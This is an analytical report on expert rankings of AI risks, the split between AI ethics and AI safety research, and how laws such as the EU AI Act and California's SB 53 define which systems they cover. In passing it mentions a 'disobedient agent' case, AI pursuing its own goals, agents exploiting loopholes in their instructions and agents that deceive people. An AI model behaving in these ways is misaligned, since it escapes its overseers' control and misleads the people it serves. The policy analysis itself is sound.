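The largest attempt to rank AI risks used the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository as its categories. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

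For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming that they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them ("pragmatic mitigations").

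Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
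| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points in average severity, so the order within this list means very little. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but most of the intervals overlap.

With pragmatic remedies, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Three of the five were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation). Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level, and warn that small changes in the definitions of harm could move a risk across it.

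These numbers are alarming, but they may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and each rated only the risks in their own areas. Domain experts have also tended to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event, such as one that killed 800 million people.

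The scale may have raised the numbers as well. Someone with no idea how bad a risk was might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the figures for the top risks. The experts clearly did more than this, because their averages differ between risks, and those for the top risks are well above the 3 that an even spread would give. But partition dependence could still have raised a very low estimate. One could test this by giving a second panel the same scale with its two mildest levels merged. Catastrophe would be defined as before, so its share of the points should stay the same unless the number of levels affects it.

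The scale also treats different kinds of harm as equal. If a million deaths and a $100 billion loss are equally catastrophic, each death counts for $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and that experts may have pictured whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Two risks with the same chance of catastrophe could therefore threaten very different harms.

### Overlapping categories at the top

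The two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe cover some of the same events. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, so this scenario counts twice at the top of the list.

They also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. If these had been a single category, its share could have been anywhere from 26.8%, if everyone who chose dangerous capabilities also chose weapons and cyberattacks, to 48.4%, if nobody chose both. The published totals don't show how many experts chose both.

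Worries about information were also split between two categories. Deliberate disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality got 21.6%. A single category covering both deepfakes and filter bubbles might have ranked first.

The risks also can't be added up, because they overlap. Eighteen risks at 10% each would total 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the figures for this reason. Funders who give each category its own budget line would in effect be adding the risks up.

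Another problem is that every category involves AI. In a comment on Slattery's (2026) forum post about the study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. He suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the risks at all, and experts might associate it with them only because people are starting to use it everywhere. The survey can't be used to test this because it has no category for B. To learn whether AI deserves its own research budget for pathogens, researchers would have to ask the same experts about A and B together and then about each separately.

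### Severity compared with what remedies can do

A funder who wants results should care more about how much remedies would reduce a risk than about how large the risk is. The table gives a rough comparison for seven risks with figures available under both scenarios. The business-as-usual figures for environmental harm and the with-remedies figures for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site, and the rest come from Saeri and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from rounded numbers.

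| Risk | Business as usual | With remedies | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
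| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |

Competitive dynamics, the category for E, ranks sixth of the seven by chance of catastrophe but joint first by points removed. Environmental harm has about the same starting chance but ranks last by points removed. Power centralisation drops from third to fifth. A funder using the first column would give competition and environmental harm almost equal weight, while one using the fourth would give competition twice as much weight as environmental harm.

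Saeri and colleagues give one possible reason for the large reductions, which is that large risks have more room to fall. The last column partly allows for this by showing the share of each risk that the remedies removed. Competition stands out even more on this measure, while the reduction for dangerous capabilities is fairly ordinary.

The second scenario, however, assumes that companies and governments make an effort to reduce AI risks. In a race, each company's main difficulty is that it risks falling behind if it makes that effort and its rivals don't. Asking experts to assume the effort therefore comes close to asking them to assume that the race is already under control. Some of the 58% may reflect that assumption, in which case a funder can learn little from that part about whether research could bring the race under control.

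The scenario also applied to every risk at once. If the experts expected fewer cyberattacks because companies would no longer rush, the benefit appears under weapons, although the remedy addresses competition. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the remedies briefly, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The study did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of the remedies, which would be more useful to a funder than another ranking of the risks.

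The results here also depend on the choice of measure. The differences in the table mainly concern the worst outcomes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the results, can also rank risks by how much remedies reduce their average severity. The risks barely differ on that measure, with all reductions between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale.

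Developers can further reduce two of the five risks that stayed above 10% (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) by filtering requests, securing their models against theft and improving alignment. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the persistence of the other three (power, inequality and environmental harm) to economic and political forces, such as the advantage of companies that already own a lot of computing power. Remedies for these would come from competition policy, labour protections and other government action, so research on them needs economists and lawyers. A funder who hired only machine learning specialists because these risks are grouped under "AI" would be poorly placed to support that research.

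### AI ethics and AI safety

Research on AI risks has split into two fields without any funder ranking the risks. People in AI ethics mostly study harms from systems already in use, such as the biased hiring model in case F. People in AI safety have concentrated on failures and misuse of increasingly capable systems, including case C. The division does not closely follow technology or remedy, since both fields study the same models and share some methods.

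*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so its papers came from an existing database and from 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both.

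By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged from the other field. Another 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements, 59 did joint work that took the disagreements seriously, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

The 95.4% figure probably overstates how hostile the divide is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether it was deliberate. A paper about a faster way to detect faulty inputs would count as disengaged simply because it was on a different topic. The scoring was also difficult. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate, and it improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their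 own scores.

The comparison of the papers' topics is more useful for deciding what to fund. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, unreliable tests, weak regulation and malicious use. They also study what people value, try to get AI systems to respect it, and develop audits. About 31% of the 59 papers doing joint work dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the joint papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while 20% of the disengaged papers did. Joint work has so far been mostly about values and governance, with little engineering.

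Some of the shared remedies have only a name in common. Ethics and safety researchers both want explanations of what a model is doing, but an ethics researcher may want one that a rejected job applicant can understand and use to appeal, while a safety researcher may want to trace the internal activity that makes an agent deceive people. One tool is unlikely to do both. But autoencoders, which compress a model's internal activity into simpler features, have helped ethics researchers find bias and safety researchers find concepts that a model uses. A single laboratory could reasonably develop autoencoders for C and F together.

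Testing offers the best case for joint work on a shared remedy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found complaints in both ethics and safety research that tests often don't measure what people think they measure. An ethics paper observed that many benchmarks never clearly define what they are supposed to measure. A safety paper found that a tool meant to detect whether a model believed a statement might only be detecting features such as the word "not". Audits of hiring models and of disobedient agents need different test questions, but a method for checking whether a test is valid could improve both.

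Joint work also matters where one field's remedy causes the other field's problem. Publishing a model's weights can do this, and filters that reduce toxic language have also made models treat text about marginalised groups less fairly. Grouping risks by cause would not bring the two fields' researchers together, because a biased filter and a terrorist with a downloaded model have almost nothing in common as causes.

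Competition is the clearest shared cause. Papers from both fields largely agree that it weakens safety precautions, and differ mainly over whether companies and states could make binding promises to one another. Yet only about 14% to 16% of the papers in each of the three smaller groups discuss it. Among papers doing joint work, those from ethics also neglect public oversight. Only one of the 21 took up questions such as auditing and incident reporting, compared with 13 of the 38 from safety. Research on how to enforce the same rules on every company would help with E, and through it with both C and F. Neither field would have to accept the other's view of which harm is worse, so this research is probably the easiest place for a funder to start.

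### From categories to budgets

These studies give reasons to expect that a change of grouping would shift research funding, but none of them tracked research funding. The financial aid experiments recorded what people recommended, and the Delphi study recorded what experts feared. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted papers and left the influence of funding an open question. Paper counts are a poor measure of spending because an expensive experiment and a short essay can each count as one paper.

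Google DeepMind's decision to leave structural risks out of its technical plan comes closer to a real example of categories shaping priorities, since the company drew its categories and chose its scope in the same document. But it might have made the same choice with any set of categories, because developers can do little about norms and institutions. Similarly, the EPA's spending matched its laws better than its experts' ranking, but the laws had brought money and staff as well as categories, so one can't tell how much the categories alone affected spending.

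Better evidence would come from a funder that reorganised its programmes while keeping its total budget about the same. If it replaced an AI programme and a biology programme with one for pathogens and one for disobedient agents, researchers could compare its grants for A, B and C before and after the change, and compare them with the grants of a similar funder that had not reorganised. A cheaper test would be to give two panels of reviewers the same applications under different headings and compare what they chose to fund. MIT Sloan reports that a follow-up to the Delphi study will examine whether AI developers and large companies are responding to the risks in proportion to the experts' concern. That will show whether effort follows the experts' ranking, but not whether a different grouping would change priorities, because everyone involved will use the same 24 categories.

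## Effects on what the law covers

When a legislature puts a category into a statute, that category determines whom a regulator can inspect and fine. The legislature may not revisit it for years, whereas a foundation can redraw its categories before the next round of grants. A law's regulatory scope is the set of systems, actors and activities to which its duties apply. If the duties apply only to AI systems, the law doesn't cover a person who makes a pathogen without AI (case B) or a manager who turns women down without using a model.

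### Defining a law by the term "AI"

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) argues that legislators should not use the term "AI" to decide which systems a law covers. Schuett would accept the term if it could be defined well enough, so he drew up six requirements for a legal definition.

Four of the six requirements for a legal definition come from higher law. A definition must not cover cases that need no regulation, because EU measures may not go further than necessary. It must not omit cases that do need regulation, or the law will fail to achieve its aim. It must be precise, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it. For these last two requirements, Schuett cites a 1926 US Supreme Court ruling against statutes so vague that people of common intelligence have to guess at their meaning. The other two requirements are good drafting practice. A definition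 should be easy to apply and should still work as technology advances.

He finds that existing definitions of AI fail the first three. Many compare machines with human intelligence, which has no generally accepted definition either. Others refer to systems that achieve goals. This covers game-playing programs, which need no regulation, but leaves out a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car doesn't achieve its goal.

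*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reviewed 100 official definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions so broad that they would count a sundial as AI, and another third did not define AI at all.

One objection is that statutes are full of vague words and courts still apply them. Schuett answers that some words are vaguer than others and that "AI" is very vague. Leaving judges to define it would also only change who has to solve the problem. He admits that lawyers in common-law countries may prefer that approach, since they are more used to definitions that courts develop.

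### Naming what makes a system risky

Schuett proposes that legislators name the sources of the risk they want to reduce, which he sorts into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Legislators concerned about agents that exploit loopholes in their instructions might name reinforcement learning, and those concerned about mistaken arrests might name facial recognition. For consumer protection, they might name the ability to make decisions with legal effects. The law would then cover an assistant that buys things but not one that only remembers birthdays.

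He then marks his own proposal against the same six requirements. "No" means that a definition of that kind fails.

| Requirement | "AI" | How it is made | What it is used for | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't cover too much | No | No | Yes | No |
| Doesn't cover too little | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to apply | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
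| Survives technical progress | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

His three alternatives are clearer than "AI", but all of them leave out things that matter, and two also cover too much. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move objects, but only the robot is likely to crush someone.

Schuett proposes combining the three kinds of definition. For example, a law could cover facial recognition systems that police use and that rely on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Each added condition makes the law more precise but also excludes more systems, and covering too little was already the one fault that all three kinds shared. A police force could avoid the law by switching to a system trained in another way, even if that system led to the same wrongful arrests.

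He acknowledges that the approach is also harder to use for very general systems, because they have no particular application to name. For these, he suggests naming capabilities that might lead to such systems, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That definition would also cover a chess program that learns by playing against itself.

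So a broad and simple definition has some advantages. It is hard to evade by changing a training method, and Schuett grants that definitions of AI last well, some of them for decades. If the definition covers nearly all software, companies also have less room to argue that it excludes their products. The law then has to use other provisions to decide which systems to regulate, and Schuett thought the European Commission had done this in its 2021 proposal. He called the word "AI" there an "empty shell" because the lists of techniques and uses in the annexes largely determined what the law covered.

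### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines several of the principles described earlier in this report. It defines the systems it covers by their technology. A system must be machine-based, have some degree of autonomy and infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system's use then determines its tier. The Act bans some practices, puts others in a high-risk tier, requires only transparency for a third group and leaves the rest almost unregulated. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products or is used in one of eight listed areas.

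The same duties apply across the high-risk tier. The tier covers critical infrastructure and employment, so it can include both the faulty grid controller (D) and the biased hiring model (F). The makers of both must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. Few of these duties would count as shared under the strict rule for shared remedies. For example, overseeing a grid requires an operator who can take over within seconds, while overseeing a hiring model requires a recruiter with time to review a rejected application and the authority to reverse it.

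Because the Act covers uses as different as power grids and job interviews, it words its duties broadly and leaves European standards bodies to work out the details for each use. The Commission asked for those standards by April 2025, but they were late.

Negotiators added separate rules for general-purpose models near the end of the talks. Every provider must document its model for the companies that build on it, among other duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. These extra duties matter most for the pathogen made with AI (A) and the disobedient agent (C).

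### Whether the Act follows risk

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports regulation by risk but argues that the Act only partly delivers it. He is a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, so his complaints about excessive burdens warrant some caution, though he also complains that the Act misses some harms.

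His most persuasive criticism is of the closed list of uses. A tool that finds duplicate records can count as high-risk because of the sector it is used in, and its provider can claim an exemption but must document why. But a robot that keeps elderly people company may fall outside the high-risk tier because it is not legally a medical device. The Act does not cover military systems.

Ebers also finds little evidence behind the list. The Commission conceded that good data on harm from AI were scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation that included closed questions with suggested answers. Parliament and the member states then added further uses with little explanation.

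He would also like benefits to count. Some opaque medical systems are more accurate than ones that doctors can interpret, and the EU's rules on medical devices let a manufacturer show that the benefit outweighs the risk. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument for the same device.

Another of Ebers's objections has the opposite implication. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, and he says that one can't grade violations of rights from trivial to serious as one can grade risks. If he is right, a woman whom a hiring model rejects because of her sex has a complaint even if the model's average error is small, and measuring risk more carefully would not help her much.

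Ebers and Schuett disagree about certainty. Ebers prefers judging each system by the danger it poses, but a company can check a list in an afternoon, while a case-by-case assessment might take months and end in court. The list will misclassify some borderline systems, but the Commission can amend it. Ebers himself thinks the Commission could fix much of what he criticises through such amendments and its guidelines.

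He also thinks the rules for general-purpose models are wrong in principle, because they regulate a technology when the risk lies in its uses, which a provider can't foresee. This argument is less convincing for A. When someone asks a chatbot about pathogens, there is no regulated application or employer to inspect, and only the developer can train the model to refuse.

### A definition both too broad and too narrow

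Ebers thinks the Act's definition of AI covers almost all software. The main exception is programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act's duties were designed for machine learning, which can be opaque and unpredictable, so he objects that makers of simpler and more controllable software have to meet them too.

In *AI or More*, a post on the Oxford Law Blogs, Raimond Dufour and three co-authors drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem. They thought the 2021 draft already covered calculators and decision trees, so they proposed extending the law to all digital technology and renaming it the "Technology Regulation". Duties would still depend on risk, so harmless inventions would avoid most of them.

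An employer might replace a biased hiring model with a points formula that a manager wrote by hand. The formula deducts points for gaps in employment and so rejects many mothers. Under the exception, the Act probably no longer covers the employer, although the same women may still be without jobs. Dufour's proposal would bring the formula back under the Act, but not a manager who deducts the points in her head. Extending the definition would help only if the duties changed too. Otherwise it would worsen the problem Ebers complains of, because the Act's rules on training data make no sense for a formula that has none.

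### The 2026 amendments

The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) brought a version of them into force on 27 July 2026. The most obvious effect was to delay the high-risk duties. In the eight listed areas, which include employment and critical infrastructure according to the National Law Review, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI inside regulated products, they start in August 2028. Until then, F depends on ordinary discrimination law, as it did before the Act.

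The amendments also narrowed the Act's meaning of "safety component". It now leaves out AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience, unless, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, its failure would endanger health or safety. This could matter for D, because the Act covers AI in electricity supply as a safety component. A provider could now argue that its grid controller is only a tool for cutting costs, but the exception should usually keep the controller covered, since hospitals and traffic lights need electricity.

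The largest change was for machinery, which legislators took out of most of the AI Act's high-risk regime because the Act overlapped with the EU's machinery regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For some other products, the Commission can now remove particular AI Act duties where product law gives equivalent protection. To decide this, officials have to compare what the two laws achieve, which is close to grouping by remedy.

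Two new bans in the European Union's AI Act depend partly on the remedies a provider has put in place. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The bans cover systems intended for this, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Two companies could therefore sell equally capable image generators, one lawfully and the other unlawfully, because only one had reasonable safeguards.

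Other laws still overlap with the Act. The same package of proposals would amend the EU's data protection and cybersecurity rules, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that those parts were still under negotiation after the AI part had passed.

### Counting operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Legislators use the number of operations as a stand-in for capability, as they could use perplexity, and developers can estimate that number before training begins. The measure is precise and easy to apply, as Schuett requires.

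Ebers doubts that the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold tracks risk. Risk also depends on how a model is built and where people use it, and models trained with fewer operations have sometimes outperformed larger ones. He adds that France and Germany lobbied for a threshold high enough to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

New figures have strengthened his second point. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) also quotes the remark that many used "considerably less", and reports a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A law that covered only individual models above 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of them, but a law that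 covered a whole company once any of its models crossed that threshold might still reach Anthropic. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with the company's strongest models having used more.

The EU's lower line probably still covers many of these models, though "under 10²⁶" doesn't show how far under. It will cover fewer as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in computing power. Suppose training a model to a dangerous level of skill in biology once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After one threefold improvement, training an equally dangerous model takes 10²⁶, which no longer exceeds California's line. After three more such improvements, it takes about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's line as well.

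backslashN worries about a further consequence. Some plans for international agreements rely on monitoring the few computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models, and smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough. Nesov's answer is that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities really need, which is unknown.

Lowering the threshold every year would cover more and more harmless models. It would be better to use the threshold to decide who has to run tests, and the test results to decide which duties follow. The Act leaves room for this, because the Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks to it. Even a perfect threshold would do little for D or F, since a small program can black out a city or reject every woman who applies.

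### A thousand documents

It is hard to judge from a few statutes whether lawmakers elsewhere have covered the right risks. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* announced a much wider survey in April 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps an archive of laws, standards and similar documents about AI. MIT researchers used language models to rate more than 1,000 of these documents against the 24 subdomains of MIT's risk taxonomy.

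| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI systems interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the first group may be ahead because these risks fit established legal ideas or have technical standards. If so, lawmakers have acted where remedies were available. Power centralisation is the most striking absence, since 272 experts ranked it fourth of the 24 risks by severity. Its remedies lie largely in competition policy and other general law, so lawmakers may be dealing with some of it in statutes that don't mention AI.

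The survey can't settle that, because the archive includes only documents that directly and substantively address AI. It would leave out a general discrimination law, or a rule that every DNA supplier must screen its orders. An empty space on the map therefore means that few AI documents mention a risk, but other laws may still regulate it well.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the results. Most of the documents are American, federal and only proposed, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative took its snapshot in March 2026, before the EU's amendments. The models also tended to count a document as covering a risk when it merely used the language of governance. Nearly every law contains such language, so this could have inflated the ranking of "governance failure" in particular, which came second.

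The update offers much less on remedies. Its new classifications cover risks, actors, sectors, stages of a system's life, legal status and technical scope. The archive also has labels for governance strategies, such as ways of securing compliance, but nobody has combined them with the new classifications to show which remedies the documents require for which risks. A table of these pairings would be more useful to a legislator than another count of topics.

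### The six cases under a law built on remedies

Schuett quotes two American law professors, Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who say we need rules against unsafe driving, not rules on whether a car with autonomous features is a robot. A law built on remedies would apply the same reasoning to other cases. Legislators would start with a measure that works, find whoever can carry it out, and require them to do so whether or not AI is involved.

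| Case | EU AI Act, as amended | Law built on remedies | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pathogen made with AI | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | The same duties, plus screening by DNA suppliers | AI regulator, biosecurity agency |
| B. Pathogen made without AI | Outside | Screening by DNA suppliers | Biosecurity agency |
| C. Disobedient agent | Duties on the model's provider, if the model poses systemic risk | Testing, monitoring and access limits, plus prompt fixes for software flaws | AI regulator, cybersecurity agency |
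| D. Grid failure | High-risk duties from December 2027, if the AI is a safety component | Manual override and spare capacity, whatever controls the grid | Energy regulator |
| E. Race to release unsafe systems | Covered only in that rivals in the EU market share the same duties | The same tests before release for every developer | AI regulator, with foreign counterparts |
| F. Biased hiring model | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Audits of hiring decisions, however the employer makes them | Equality body or labour inspectorate |

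The law now covers B and many people who have never built an AI system, including DNA suppliers, makers of ordinary software, operators of grids with old controllers, and managers who hire by instinct. It no longer covers the tool that finds duplicate records. Coverage of C and E changes least, because AI developers have to carry out most of the remedies for them.

The wider scope has drawbacks, which F shows most clearly. Auditing every employer would be absurd, since a café that hires two people a year has no statistics to audit. AI can do harm on a larger scale, since one faulty model can reject applicants at hundreds of companies. But a legislator can address scale directly, for example by requiring an audit of any method that screens more than 10,000 applicants a year. This rule would cover the popular model and a very large employer's points formula, but not the café.

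### Gaps, duplicated duties and expertise

A general AI law is useful when a new harm appears. The two bans of 2026 could be added to the AI Act, which already had a list of prohibitions, penalties and officials to enforce them. Under separate remedy laws, legislators would first have had to decide whether image generators belonged with privacy, child protection or product safety. A law built on remedies also does little where no remedy is known, which may be true of the most capable version of C. It can still require developers to test for the danger, report what they find and hold back a model that fails.

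One argument against the AI Act is that it duplicates duties in other laws. Ebers notes that the Act and the EU's data protection law both require human oversight but define it differently. The maker of a medical device has to work with two definitions of "importer". Different authorities may also investigate the same conduct, and at worst fine a company twice for it. Moving duties into sector laws, as the EU has done for machinery, would remove much of this overlap for a company that works in one sector. It would increase the overlap for the developer of a general-purpose model, which might have to answer to a health agency, an energy regulator and an equality body about the same model.

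Remedy laws make it easier for businesses to tell whether they are covered. A supplier knows whether it ships DNA, whereas a software company may need a lawyer to learn whether its program "infers". Uncertainty returns when officials have to decide whether two measures give equivalent protection, and businesses will have to wait for the Commission to decide this for each product.

Expertise is the best argument for a single AI regulator. Few people can examine a frontier model, and a labour inspectorate is unlikely to hire those who can. The European Union's amending regulation calls for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to have enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge. It also gives the Office sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, with some exceptions, such as where a sector already has its own supervisor. According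 to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Office can now demand information, run evaluations and impose fines, including up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

But judging D or F requires knowledge of the activity as well as the model, such as how much spare capacity a grid needs or what counts as a fair reason for rejecting an applicant. It is more sensible to limit an AI law to the developers of general-purpose models, since only they can train, test and restrict those models, and to put most other duties in the laws for each activity. The AI regulator could then lend its engineers to the labour inspectorate when a hiring case depended on how a model works, and the inspectorate would still decide whether the employer had discriminated.
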